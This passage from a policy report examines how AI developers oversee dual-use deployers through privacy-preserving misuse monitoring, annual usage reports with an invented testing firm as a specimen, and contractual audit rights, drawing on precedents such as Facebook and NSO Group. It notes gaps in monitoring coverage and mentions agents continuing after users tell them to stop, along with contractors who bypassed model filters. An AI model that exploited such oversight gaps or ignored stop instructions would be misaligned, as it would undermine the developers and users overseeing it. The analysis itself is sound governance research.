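The investigation in the last step may be harder than it sounds. Abdullahi reports that the customer's team reviews the flagged transcripts, but Exame, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that the stored records are in a protected format that the customer's staff can't read directly. A team with only a reference number would presumably have to match it to a readable log of its own. Without one, it might know that something had gone wrong but be unable to find out what.

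Separate storage could also make it harder to catch an attacker who uses several companies' accounts. Anthropic's September announcement doesn't explain how a scan would compare records that are stored separately for two customers. Anthropic could compare the alerts from both accounts if the part of the attack run through each one was suspicious enough to trigger an alert.

Anthropic opened the system to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November 2026, after Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe had tested it privately. Customers can use it through Anthropic's own platform, Bedrock and Google Cloud, with Microsoft Foundry to follow. On Anthropic's platform it covers requests through the main programming interface, but not automatically uploaded files, the results of batch jobs or sessions of Anthropic's managed agents. The gap for managed agents is significant because agents are a large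 part of the reason for monitoring across sessions.

Eligible customers can use Fable with zero retention for internal work until they move to the new system. AWS offers this until 31 December 2026. Anthropic still checks these customers' requests in real time and can withdraw the arrangement if it finds misuse, but it relies only on request-by-request checks, which it considered inadequate in June.

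### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's system has much the same structure. The company's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes two places where the text can stay. Under zero retention, it remains on infrastructure the customer controls. In the other version, OpenAI stores it encrypted, and the customer holds the keys. Automated systems then look for patterns across related requests, including repeated attempts to get around safeguards and agents that continue after a user tells them to stop.

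When the systems find a problem, OpenAI receives only the category and severity of the alert. The customer receives the full alert and can investigate it in its own records. OpenAI may act against the account based on the category and severity alone. A customer that objects can share the relevant text to explain itself. The prospect of losing access gives customers a reason to share the text, but a weaker one if it would confirm the suspicion.

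OpenAI planned to begin the rollout in September. By late November, its developer documentation listed the system as an option for approved customers, who must set up their own storage and meet other technical requirements. OpenAI can move a customer from zero retention to the version in which it stores the encrypted text, which its staff can't read unless the law requires it.

OpenAI is testing a further step called private inference, which Metz describes as hiding prompts and answers from the company even while its technology processes them. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an OpenAI engineer, argues that encryption and secure hardware can give stronger guarantees than a written policy. He discusses techniques including remote attestation, which lets an outsider verify what software a distant computer is running. This could help show that a safety scan took place, but not what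 a customer did after receiving the results. Tetali lists appeals and incidents among the unsolved problems.

### Who must act on a flag

Under both systems, the customer knows the most about its own misuse but has little obligation to report it. Abdullahi writes that a customer's security team reports back to Anthropic after its review, but doesn't say whether this is required. According to Metz, the customer can decide how to respond. OpenAI lets customers choose whether to share the content behind an alert, and otherwise requires them to report only what the law already requires. AI law currently imposes no general duty on customers to report misuse, though other laws, such as those on data breaches, may apply in some cases.

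Anthropic and OpenAI would still know that an alert had occurred. Either could ask the customer to explain it and suspend the account if the answer was unconvincing. This works best for a customer that rarely triggers alerts, such as a hospital whose account suddenly starts producing attack code. It works much less well for a verified red team, whose approved work looks like an attack every day. If that team said an alert came from an authorised test, Anthropic would need to see the text, the system owner's permission or both to check this.

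Customers have serious reasons to want confidentiality. Law firms, banks and drug companies handle privileged legal papers, information that could move markets and reports of side effects. Rules often limit who may see this material, and a company's own reviewers already have the necessary training and clearance. Giving the data to another supplier can also mean notifying every client and changing contracts. A developer that held all its customers' secrets would also be an attractive target for spies and thieves. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, Scott DePasquale, who heads a financial-sector security group, says eight of the group's members worked with Anthropic on who would hold the data and keys, and when a human could look at the data.

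The safety argument for outside review begins with the customer's conflict of interest. An employee who confirms serious misuse may expose the company to lawsuits, embarrassment or the loss of its access to the model, and so has a reason to close the case as a false alarm. The conflict could be worse at a small testing firm, where the people who receive the alerts may be the same people whose work caused them. Gogia says that zero retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer without removing it. That may be reasonable for a bank with a large security department, but at a firm of ten testers it could mean that nobody independent reviews the alerts.

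An incident among Anthropic's contractors shows how outsiders can notice what internal controls miss. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few people at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work. The flaw gave them a way in for several weeks, including about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biology. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes, so almost all of the delay came before the tip. The case is only a partial parallel to customer misuse, because contractors aren't customers and nobody stole model weights or customer data.

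These arguments conflict less than they seem to. The customers object mainly to a developer's staff reading their prompts. That is a good reason to withhold the full text from Anthropic and OpenAI, but a weaker reason to keep the handling of alerts secret. A customer could tell a developer how many cases it had investigated, how many it had confirmed and what it had done about them without revealing a client's code or a patient's records. Neither company's public description of its system includes even this requirement.

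## The annual report: contents and information value

An annual form could collect a deployer's figures on how it handled alerts, along with facts that alerts would not reveal, such as its owners and clients. Tanjaya and Pratt found no agreed templates for documenting how people use released models and no agreement on who should do it, which leads those involved to blame one another. They suggest that the firms that build applications may be best placed to collect usage information, and model developers to combine it.

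The closest published precedent for the annual report is *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), by Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, although it covers the models developers use inside their own companies. It lists what developers should disclose about those models and weighs the benefits and risks of each kind of disclosure. Whoever designs a deployer's form needs to weigh each question in the same way and check whether the developer already has the answer.

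| Field | What it reveals | Does the developer already know? | Cross-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and ownership | Who controls the firm, and changes since approval | Identity, yes; a later change of owner, often not | Company registers |
| Models and versions | Every model in use, including rivals' and downloaded ones | Only its own | Invoices, account records |
| Purposes | What the work was for, and which tools the model could use | Only the plan in the application | A sample of contracts and permissions |
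| Volume of use | The firm's own count of requests | Yes, if it runs the model; otherwise the host does | Billing records |
| Who has access | The people behind the log-ins | The number of accounts | Staff lists |
| Safeguards changed or switched off | Gaps in the firm's own filters, logging and approvals | Only the safeguards it lifted itself | Exported settings, tests |
| Fine-tuned versions | Models the firm has trained further, and on what | Only if the training ran on its platform | Platform records, computing bills |
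| Resale | Products and clients that reach the model through the firm | Approved products, but not clients | The firm's website, clients' records |
| Incidents | Misuse and near-misses that the firm found | Only its own alerts | Alert reference numbers |
| Internal reviews | How many alerts and logs staff checked, and with what result | No | Dated review notes |
| Officer's signature | Who answers for the contents | No | Company registers |

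When the developer already has the volume figure, it can use the volume field to test how accurately a firm reports. If the firm gets this number badly wrong, the developer has reason to doubt the answers it can't check. The internal reviews field may contain the most new information on the form, but a firm could invent its answer, and only someone who saw the review notes would know.

A list of every model in use would show when a firm plans an attack with one company's model and writes the code with another's, which neither developer could see alone. But few customers would want to tell Anthropic how much they spend with OpenAI, so the list would work better in a report to a regulator.

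### A specimen

Orrin Vale Testing, an invented firm of 62 people, tests the defences of banks and hospitals. It has 40 approved users on terms like those of Anthropic's Red Team tier, and it buys directly from the developer. Its report for the calendar year might read as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identity and ownership | Orrin Vale Testing Ltd. The two founders own 70%; an investment fund bought the other 30% in April |
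| Models and versions | The developer's model, versions 1.0 to 1.3; one downloaded model, for drafting reports |
| Purposes | 118 authorised tests for 83 clients. Tools: a network scanner and a machine for running code |
| Volume of use | 1,180,000 requests through three API keys |
| Who has access | 40 approved users on 31 December; seven joined and five left during the year |
| Safeguards changed or switched off | Developer's cyber blocks loosened, as approved. Own logging off for nine days in August during a server move |
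| Fine-tuned versions | One, of the downloaded model, trained on old test reports |
| Resale | None. Clients receive written findings only |
| Incidents | One. A tester scanned a machine outside the range the client had agreed to, stopped after 20 minutes and told the client |
| Internal reviews | 31 alerts: 29 from authorised tests, one from the scan above, one unexplained |
| Officer's signature | Chief operating officer, 31 January |

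The developer's records show 1,640,000 requests, 460,000 more than Orrin Vale declared. The records include 452,000 requests made through a fourth key that isn't in the firm's report. An administrator created that key in June, and it is busiest between midnight and five in the morning. On the three keys the firm listed, the two sets of figures agree to within 1%. That agreement counts against the most innocent explanation, that Orrin Vale counted tasks instead of requests. An agent can send dozens of requests to finish a single task, so counting tasks would have made the firm's figures too low on every key.

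The developer would then ask who uses the key, for which clients and with whose permission. Several answers are plausible:

- The key belongs to a tool that retests clients' systems overnight, and the person who filled in the form didn't know about it. Orrin Vale corrects the report, and the developer asks what else that person might have missed.
- A client has been using the key directly. The "none" under resale is then false, and the firm has been running a service without approval.
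- Nobody at the firm recognises the key. The developer cancels it at once, and both companies treat it as stolen.

If the answer is slow to arrive, the developer can suspend the fourth key without cutting off the 40 users. The developer might never have asked without the firm's own figure, since heavy traffic that looks like an attack is normal for a testing firm.

This check is better at catching carelessness, or an employee who hides something from management, than at catching a firm that lies, because the firm could copy the total from its invoices. The developer could make this harder by asking for volume by project, which invoices don't show, but it would then need the firm's project records to check the answer.

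### Reports, incident reports, attestations and logs

Orrin Vale's out-of-range scan would look different in each kind of record. A usage log is automatic and continuous, and would contain the request, the address and the time, but would not show that the address was outside the contract. An incident report is written soon after a single event and would explain the mistake in time for the developer to act on it. An attestation is a signed statement that a control exists, for example that testers get written permission before each test. Orrin Vale could sign that statement truthfully even though a tester had scanned an address outside the contract.

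The annual report adds the total number of tests, which helps in judging how serious a mistake is. One bad scan in 118 tests suggests a slip, while one in three would suggest that the firm doesn't control its staff. The year's figures can also reveal missing incident reports, for example if the firm declares four incidents and the developer has heard about only one. US hospitals similarly report individual injuries from medical devices and submit a yearly summary.

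The annual report is partly an attestation because an officer signs it, and it has the same weakness as other attestations. Signing gives the officer a reason to ask colleagues awkward questions, but the signature doesn't prove that anyone asked them.

### What a yearly cycle misses

Claude Fable went from version 5 in June 2026 to version 5.2 in November. By then, a firm that reported in June would have replaced the model it described, perhaps twice. It wouldn't have needed new approval, because Anthropic gives verified customers access to new models as they come out. A firm approved to analyse malware with one model could therefore use a much more capable one for months before its next report was due.

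The delay also allows evidence to be deleted. Orrin Vale signed its report on 31 January. A developer that deletes text after 30 days would have no text left from the year the report covers, although it could still read requests made in January with the unexplained key. Anthropic wouldn't have even those requests for customers with zero data retention for internal work. Account and billing records last longer, but they don't show what anyone asked.

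Quarterly reports would reveal new models and new owners sooner, but could take up to four times the work. They wouldn't solve the evidence problem if each report arrived a month after the quarter ended. It would be better to require the deployer to keep its own logs until someone has had time to check the annual report, which means at least 13 or 14 months. That is more than twice the EU's six-month minimum for high-risk systems, and it leaves sensitive text exposed to theft for longer.

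Event-triggered updates arrive while the evidence still exists. The EU's code of practice for developers combines scheduled and event-triggered reporting. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), developers that sign it must update the safety reports on their most capable models at least every six months and report within five days of a confirmed update to a model. Deployers could also have five days to report a new owner, a disabled safeguard, a new product for clients or a serious incident. They needn't report a new model version, because the developer already knows about it. Instead, the developer could ask customers to reconfirm their purposes whenever it releases a much more capable model.

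With event-triggered updates, silence can mean either that nothing happened or that nobody reported it. An annual report forces the firm to say whether anything happened. For most deployers of dual-use models, a short notice of each important change plus one annual report seems better than four full reports a year.

### Annual reports on biometric identification in the EU

Article 26(10) of the EU's AI Act will require deployers to report each year on one narrow use, "post-remote" biometric identification, to the market surveillance authority and the data protection authority. Police do this, for example, when they run recorded camera footage through face recognition to find a suspect. Deployers can combine several deployments in one report and leave out sensitive operational data. The article doesn't list what else the report must contain.

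Two other records make these reports easier to check. The deployer must document every use in the police file, and either authority can ask to see that record, again without sensitive operational data. To search for a particular suspect, the deployer must also request authorisation within 48 hours from a court or an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and subject to judicial review. An authority could therefore compare the yearly total with the number of authorisations. The two wouldn't match exactly, because the first identification of a possible suspect from objective facts needs no authorisation, but a large gap would be worth investigating.

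According to the European Commission's *Recital 36*, in the Act's preamble, national authorities should receive a notification of each use of live biometric identification and send the Commission an annual report on these uses.

Nobody yet knows how well Article 26(10) will work. The July 2026 amendments did not change its wording but postponed its application to 2 December 2027. Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, existing systems intended for public authorities, which would include most police systems, can have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

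### The US federal inventories

American federal agencies have more experience with annual reporting. A December 2020 executive order required them to publish inventories of their AI uses, and Congress wrote the requirement into law two years later. The White House Office of Management and Budget collects the inventories.

The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Agencies classed 445 of them as "high-impact", meaning the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Only about half of all the entries (1,818) describe AI that was deployed or piloted, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt, and other agencies can leave out national security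 uses, so the inventory omits many of the uses most like those of a dual-use model.

Even the growth rate is uncertain. GovExec reports a 105% increase from 1,757 uses in 2024, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports nearly 70%. The lower rate fits the 2024 total of 2,133 given in PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies*. The two totals probably come from earlier and later versions of the 2024 list.

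Much of the growth was also in reporting rather than use. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, which accounts for more than a quarter of the total increase from 2,133. A spokeswoman told FedScoop that NASA's use hadn't changed much and that the agency had started to include research projects. Some agencies don't keep the permanent ID numbers that would let a reader follow one use from year to year. A regulator that changed its form every year would have the same trouble comparing deployers' reports over time.

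The high-impact label shows how a definition can affect what agencies report. In April 2026 agencies had to apply minimum safeguards to certain high-impact uses or stop them. Around that time, several agencies edited their inventories and in some cases removed the label. Agencies decided that another 110 uses were not high-impact, although they were of a kind presumed to be. Many of those agencies argued that the AI wasn't the "principal basis" for a decision. Some of these judgements may be correct, but Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the earlier rules, told FedScoop that the phrase could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. Similar arguments could arise over the meaning of "resale" or "safeguard" on a deployer's form.

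### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, has checked the inventories several times. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found incomplete or inaccurate data from 15 of the 20 agencies that reported AI uses. Two agencies had listed items that they later decided weren't AI.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the most detailed check, which covers the AI inventory of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the tax agency. The IRS had 126 active AI uses in June 2025, up from the 10 it reported in August 2022. GAO found at least one quality problem in 62 of the inventory's entries. More than a quarter of uses had no stated benefit, and nearly a tenth didn't show whether the AI was active or what stage it had reached. One entry covered a tool for choosing which tax returns to audit for research, and two other units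 were now using it to choose audits for suspected non-compliance.

The omissions were more serious. The inventory left out several AI tools that criminal investigators used to gather information online. It also left out the AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities, including by biometrics. IRS officials said they hadn't known that ID.me was using AI. The criminal investigators said the rules on commercial tools had been unclear, and that they might also have withheld entries to avoid revealing their methods.

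GAO found the gaps in the IRS's AI inventory by reading other documents and interviewing staff, because an inventory can't show what is missing from it. As of May 2025, the IRS had not reviewed its existing contracts to see which involved AI. A full list of contracts, like the registers of technology suppliers that EU banks keep, would have given it a place to start.

Staffing also affected reporting. In early 2025 the IRS suspended its own quality reviews after cuts to the team that ran them. The team then accepted entries with little more than a name and a contact, because it considered a partial entry better than none. The Small Business Administration published its first inventory only in March 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a separate report on small business programmes. Officials couldn't explain why the agency hadn't published one earlier, citing poor records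 and staff turnover.

A developer would have a big advantage over the White House because it knows which customers owe it a report and can see when one is missing. It could also cut off customers that don't reply. This threat would probably produce more complete forms than federal agencies have submitted, but it would also give a firm more reason to hide anything that might lead the developer to cut it off. So although the federal record is good evidence of how often honest organisations make mistakes, it is weak evidence of how often dishonest ones would lie.

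### Paperwork and small firms

One objection to annual reports is that deployers will copy last year's answers, nobody will read them, and small firms will suffer most. The IRS case supports part of this objection. Checking entries properly required meeting the people responsible for each one, and the checks stopped when the staff left. A developer with thousands of reporting customers could easily have the same problem.

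The reporting burden also falls more heavily on small firms. If the full form took 40 hours, it would take up about 0.2% of the working year at a firm of ten and about 0.002% at a firm of 1,000. One week of one person's time wouldn't ruin most testing firms, but it would be hard to justify if the answers changed nothing. Stein and colleagues recommend that governments request a piece of information, analyse it and then judge whether it was useful. A field that has prompted no questions in two or three years should probably be removed from the form.

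The developer could save its customers more time by filling in what it already knows. This makes sense for identity and model versions, but it would defeat the purpose of the volume field. If the developer had printed 1,640,000 on Orrin Vale's form, the chief operating officer might simply have signed it, and the fourth key would have stayed hidden.

EU law offers a precedent for simpler forms. Under the July amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), small and mid-sized providers of high-risk systems can submit simplified technical documentation on an official form, but they must still meet the same level of protection.

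Thresholds would do more to reduce the burden if they depended mainly on what the model will do for the customer. Size alone is a poor guide, since ten testers with an unrestricted attack model may deserve more attention than a bank with 50,000 staff on an ordinary chatbot. The EU's law on online platforms does use size, reserving its strictest duties for services with more than 45 million users in the EU. A workable scale might look like this, though the exact numbers are open to argument.

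| Deployer | What it would file |
|---|---|
| Ordinary safeguards, fewer than 100 business clients | Serious incidents only |
| Ordinary safeguards, 100 or more business clients | Incidents, and a yearly page on ownership, volume and resale |
| Loosened safeguards, up to 10 users, no clients | Incidents, and a yearly page on ownership, access and purposes |
| Loosened safeguards, more than 10 users or any clients | The full annual report, and notices of important changes |
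| Loosened safeguards for work on critical systems | The same, whatever the firm's size |

The main loss is information about misuse of ordinary access. Ordinary safeguards can fail, as the reports behind the June 2026 export directive suggested, and an attacker who got around them could be a customer of a small deployer in the top row. That deployer would file nothing unless it noticed a serious incident. A regulator would also lose the totals for small deployers, so it couldn't tell whether ten incidents among them came from a hundred firms or ten thousand.

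Thresholds also go out of date. If next year's ordinary model can do what this year's restricted one does, the top row will contain customers with access to capabilities that require approval today. The developer would have to review the scale with each major release.

Some firms would also structure their accounts to stay below a reporting threshold. A company with 30 testers could open three accounts through three subsidiaries, each with ten users and no declared clients, and file three one-page reports. The developer could prevent this by combining the user counts of all companies with the same owner, so even the shortest annual form should ask about ownership.

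## Audit rights in contracts with model users

If Orrin Vale Testing never explains its fourth key, the developer can cancel the key or close the account, but it can't read the firm's project files or question the administrator who created the key unless the firm agrees. Under an audit right, the customer agrees as a condition of buying that the seller may later examine its records, systems or premises. Banks have audit rights over many of their technology suppliers because financial regulators insist on them.

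### The parts of an audit clause

Meta has a detailed audit clause in its Platform Terms, which cover companies that build apps using data from Facebook and Instagram. The clause protects personal data, not AI models, but Meta's position resembles a model developer's because Meta gives many outside companies access to something they could misuse, and much of the misuse would happen on computers it doesn't control.

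| Part of the clause | Meta's version |
|---|---|
| Who may audit | Meta, or outside auditors, lawyers and forensic analysts working at its direction |
| Frequency | Once a calendar year, unless a special trigger applies |
| Special triggers | A legal demand, a suspected breach, a change of owner, or a need to check that the app maker has deleted data or fixed a problem |
| Notice | Ten business days in writing, or less if Meta decides that a trigger requires faster access |
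| Scope | Systems and records that involve the data, on site or remotely, and staff who can answer questions |
| Copying of records | Not mentioned |
| Confidentiality | No duty on Meta in these terms |
| Cost | The app maker repays Meta's reasonable costs if the audit finds any breach |
| Correction | As soon as reasonably practicable, with follow-up audits |
| Failure to respond in time | Meta may suspend or remove the app and end its other agreements with the company |
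| After the contract ends | The right lasts one more year, counted from proof that the company has stopped using the data or deleted it |

Some of these terms would need changes for a dual-use model. With ten business days' notice, a deployer could delete relevant logs on schedule before the auditor arrives. If the deployer keeps logs for 30 days and the developer becomes suspicious about requests made 20 days ago, those entries would be 34 days old by the time the auditor arrives two weeks later, and the deployer would already have deleted them. Meta can shorten the notice if it suspects a breach, but it would be simpler to require the deployer to stop deleting logs as soon as it receives notice.

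An auditor's right to copy logs is harder to settle. An auditor who can read a log but not copy it will have only notes if the deployer later disputes a finding. But a testing firm's logs may describe flaws that its clients haven't fixed yet, and a stolen copy would help an attacker. A reasonable compromise would let the auditor copy only the entries that support a finding and set a date for destroying the copies.

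Meta's rule on audit costs could be harsh on small firms, since even a minor breach can make the deployer liable for the full cost of the audit. It also gives Meta a reason to find something wrong. Charging deployers only for serious breaches would mostly fix both problems.

A developer that runs its own model can enforce the clause without going to court, by cutting off a customer that refuses an audit. A firm with something serious to hide may still prefer to lose the model and keep its records private. The extra year in Meta's clause is meant for such cases, but by then the developer has already used its main threat and would probably have to sue.

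### What model developers' terms contain

Meta appears to be the only large model developer whose standard terms include a right to audit customers, and the evidence that this right covers its AI models is second-hand. *Meta Audit and Enforcement Rights*, an entry by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, summarizes the terms for paid access to Meta's Llama models as allowing Meta to audit any customer's app at any time. The entry is rated only "medium confidence", and it refers to "platform data", a phrase from Meta's Platform Terms, so ConductAtlas may have confused those terms with the Llama terms.

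ConductAtlas labels the audit right as unique among the 325 platforms it compares. It also tracks Anthropic and OpenAI, so it presumably found no equivalent in their standard terms. Those terms are weak evidence of what is in the contracts that large customers negotiate privately, or in the addenda that Anthropic requires from some companies in its cyber programme.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as ConductAtlas quotes them, let the company suspend a customer for breaking its usage rules and owe nothing for lost data or profits.

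OpenAI's *Business Terms* let customers build its models into their own products and offer them to end users. Its services agreement bases usage charges on OpenAI's own count, which may help explain why audit clauses are rare in the industry. Sellers of ordinary software often audit customers to find unpaid copies, but a developer that runs the model already has the count and so lacks the usual commercial reason to audit.

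ConductAtlas' *Audit Rights* describes a published right for business customers to audit how OpenAI handles their data. In the version on Law Insider's *Common use of Processing Requirements Clause in Contracts*, the customer pays for the audit, must disrupt OpenAI's business as little as possible and must keep the results confidential. Where the law permits, OpenAI may offer a summary of an outside audit instead. If OpenAI wanted to audit its customers, it could offer them much the same protections.

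Some lawyers now advise developers to ask for audit rights, mainly to help them keep a model's documentation up to date after customers modify it, rather than to detect misuse. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's guide to the EU's AI Act, covers customers that fine-tune a general-purpose model. A customer that uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training will normally count as the provider of a new model, with a provider's duties. Below that level, the Act doesn't settle who must update the documentation. Orrick reads the Commission's guidelines as making the original developer responsible, unless the customer sells the result under its own name.

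The Act doesn't require the customer to tell the developer what it changed, so Orrick recommends putting that duty in the contract. The customer would promise to report modifications promptly, supply documentation, accept audits and pay any fines that its breach causes. An audit designed for this purpose would examine how the customer trained the model but might not examine how the customer then used it, so a clause for dual-use models should cover use as well as modification.

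### Passing the clause down

A contract normally binds only the parties to it. Suppose the software company in the code checker example pays a contractor to store its logs. An audit right over the software company doesn't give Anthropic access to the contractor's computers unless the contractor has also agreed to it. Lawyers handle this with a "flow-down" clause, which requires each company to put the same terms in its contract with the next. OpenAI's *Professional Services Security Measures* similarly require OpenAI's subcontractors to follow any extra policies that a customer imposes on OpenAI.

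Meta's terms apply this approach to data use. An app maker can hire a contractor only if the contractor agrees in writing to use the data solely on the app maker's behalf and to bind its own subcontractors in the same way. The app maker is responsible for any breach by its contractors or their subcontractors. If Meta asks, the app maker must list all of these companies, state how much data each receives and prove that it has written agreements with its contractors.

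The audit right is weaker for an app maker's contractors. The app maker only has to make "commercially reasonable efforts" to get a contractor's permission for an audit. If the contractor refuses, the app maker may have met its obligation even though Meta still can't see the records.

The same thing happens when one company leaves the clause out of a contract. The contractor can turn the auditor away, and so can every subcontractor below it. The developer can suspend the software company or make it drop the contractor, as Meta's terms allow, but neither step recovers the logs. The gap may also go unnoticed until someone needs the logs, so the developer should ask for copies of the lower contracts at the start.

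A developer can also contract directly with a customer that buys through another company. Anthropic did this with customers who used Claude through Google's cloud (Anthropic, 2024) and Amazon's Bedrock (Anthropic, 2024). Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* for US government buyers also bind the buyer directly when the order goes through a reseller, Carahsoft. An audit clause in such a contract would cover the software company whatever its agreement with Amazon said. It wouldn't cover the bank that uses the code checker, and Anthropic would still need Amazon's help to see the stored traffic.

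The audit clause makes more sense if it binds anyone who can direct the model or who stores its logs, and exempts clients who receive only finished work. Passing it to every end user would be expensive and mostly pointless.

### Facebook and its app makers

In 2015 Facebook learned that Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher with a personality quiz app, had passed data on users and their friends to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Facebook removed the app and demanded certificates that everyone involved had deleted the data. It received the certificates but didn't inspect anyone's computers. In March 2018 Facebook announced that, according to new reports, some of the data still existed.

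Facebook then sent forensic auditors to Cambridge Analytica's London office. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, asked them to leave because they might compromise its own investigation. Four days later, the regulator searched the office under a court warrant.

The wider problem was Facebook's oversight of app makers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) alleged that app makers generally only had to tick a box agreeing to the rules. Facebook used software to check that each app linked to a privacy policy, but didn't read the policies. In a 2013 review of apps' data use, it found one app that had made more than 450 million requests for data, about 33 times its number of monthly users.

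Facebook therefore had evidence of excessive data use well before the scandal. According to the complaint, the revenue that app makers brought in influenced how it enforced its rules against them. In 2013 it considered asking apps that spent more than $250,000 on mobile advertising to confirm that they needed their data, and cutting off those that spent less. Facebook also didn't tell its outside privacy assessor that revenue affected enforcement. It settled for $5 billion without admitting or denying most of the allegations.

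The settlement led to the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020), issued by the US Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection regulator. The order has four main requirements for app makers' access to data:

- Each app maker certifies once a year that it follows Facebook's terms, and states why it needs each type of data.
- Facebook cuts off an app maker that doesn't certify and doesn't correct this within 30 days.
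- Facebook monitors compliance with manual reviews and automated scans, and carries out audits or other tests at least once a year.
- Facebook bases penalties only on the severity and effects of a violation, the app maker's malicious conduct or history, and the law.

An independent assessor must check the whole privacy programme every two years and can't rely mainly on management's word. Meta now asks app makers detailed questions about how they use data, and Meta's *Data Protection Section* notes that some must also supply evidence. These rules fix the main weakness of the Cambridge Analytica certificates, which was that nobody checked them.

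There is little public evidence on whether the rules work. The initial report by Protiviti, the assessor, came out in 2021 and covered roughly the first six months. According to the FTC's *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order*, Protiviti found that the main elements were in place but that the gaps required "substantial additional work". The FTC listed oversight of third parties among the problem areas but redacted the details.

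One unredacted failure concerned Facebook's 2018 promise to stop sending a person's private data to any app the person hadn't used for 90 days. A coding mistake let some of these apps keep receiving data until June 2020, when a Facebook engineer noticed it, according to the FTC's *Preliminary Finding of Facts in Support of the Order to Show Cause*. A yearly certificate from the app makers could easily have missed this, because the fault was in Facebook's own software. An AI developer could make a similar mistake and leave looser safeguards switched on for a customer whose approval had ended.

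In EPIC's *Coalition Letter re Order to Show Cause and Proposed Order*, privacy groups treat the assessor's findings as a sign that the 2020 order was ineffective. Meta (2024) argues that it complied and that the FTC wrongly treats a programme with gaps as an ineffective one. Meta has a reasonable point about timing, since six months is early to judge a new system. But because of the redactions, outsiders can't tell how many false certificates, if any, the yearly checks have caught. The courts haven't settled the matter. *US FTC fights Meta's fresh attempt to stop reopening* (Yuan and Swift, 2026) reports that the two sides were still arguing in April over whether the FTC could reopen the case.

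### NSO Group and its government customers

The Israeli company NSO Group makes Pegasus, spyware that breaks into phones. Governments can use it to follow terrorists or to spy on journalists, so NSO has much the same problem with its customers as the developer of a dual-use model does. A headline collected on Access Now's *NSO Group* page reports that, according to court documents unsealed in 2024, NSO cut off 10 customers for abusing Pegasus.

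NSO publishes reports on how it handles such cases, but they have become less informative. The January 2026 report omits how many customers NSO rejected, investigated, suspended or terminated over human rights abuses, details that earlier annual reports included (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026, *Critics pan spyware maker NSO's transparency claims*). NSO left them out while it was trying to enter the US market, when it had the most to gain from looking responsible.

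Critics also object to NSO's use of the Pall Mall Process, a diplomatic effort led by France and the UK to limit the misuse of commercial hacking tools. In The Record's *Spyware maker is hijacking diplomatic efforts to limit commercial hacking*, civil society groups warn that spyware makers are using such efforts to whitewash their reputations. Apostol (2026) reports in *Spyware Vendor’s Pall Mall Claims Trigger Civil Society Backlash* that officials said they hadn't invited NSO and that submitting a consultation response didn't imply endorsement.

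Much of the public evidence of abuse has come from outsiders. Amnesty International found that someone had used Pegasus against Serbian journalists as recently as February 2025. The Hacker News' *NSO Group* page reports that Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group, found traces of it on the phone of Stelios Kouloglou, a former member of the European Parliament who was hacked while on a committee investigating spyware. Without figures on NSO's investigations, readers can't tell whether the company looked into cases like these or waited for someone else to find them. Its investigations may have prevented other abuse that the public wouldn't hear about.

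Outsiders would find it harder to do the same for AI models. Pegasus can leave traces on a victim's phone that researchers can recognise, but a hospital that recovers the code used to attack it may be unable to tell which model wrote the code, or whether a model was involved at all. Investigators would therefore depend much more on the records of the deployer, the host and the developer.

### Whether developers should police deployers

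The argument for giving developers this job has three premises:

1. Developers have access to the evidence, or can get it by contract.
2. They have the expertise to understand it.
3. They have a motive to stop misuse, because it can damage their business.

If all three premises are true, developers can find misuse and act on it without waiting for a new law. But each is less likely to be true for large customers and customers that compete with the developer.

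A developer's ability to secure audit rights depends on its bargaining power. A ten-person testing firm will probably have to accept an audit clause to get the model, while a bank buying for 50,000 staff may be able to remove it. Customers that compete with the developer have another reason to resist audits. Anthropic sells its own coding tools, and an audit of the code checker could reveal its maker's clients and the instructions that make the product work. Meta's terms expressly allow it to build products that compete with the apps it audits. An outside auditor could reduce this risk by reporting only breaches to the developer, but under Meta's clause the outside auditors work at Meta's direction.

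A regulator with a statutory power of inspection doesn't need the customer's consent or a flow-down clause. It could follow the evidence from the software company to its contractor and then to the cloud company, if the law covered all three. The EU's market surveillance authorities have such powers, but the high-risk rules leave out much dual-use work.

The strongest argument for giving developers audit rights is their expertise. A developer knows how people get around its safeguards and often sees traffic from many customers. But it may have to judge whether a client really authorised a test, and commercial interests could affect that judgement. For example, it might take a large customer's word but demand documents from a competitor. A regulator would probably understand the model less well, but it could hire specialists or require the developer to explain the evidence.

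Developers have a real motive to audit their customers. The June 2026 export directive, which followed reports of weak safeguards, took Fable off the market for 18 days. But the income from a large customer is certain, while the harm from its misuse of the model is uncertain and may fall mostly on other people. Customers can also move to a developer that asks fewer questions, a risk Anthropic accepted when it made data retention compulsory. If the customer is a competitor, the danger is instead that the developer uses a minor breach as an excuse to cut it off.

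The FTC's rule that penalties must depend on the violation, not on revenue, would be a good addition to AI contracts. An independent party would have to check that developers followed it, since Facebook allegedly hid from its own assessor that it considered revenue.

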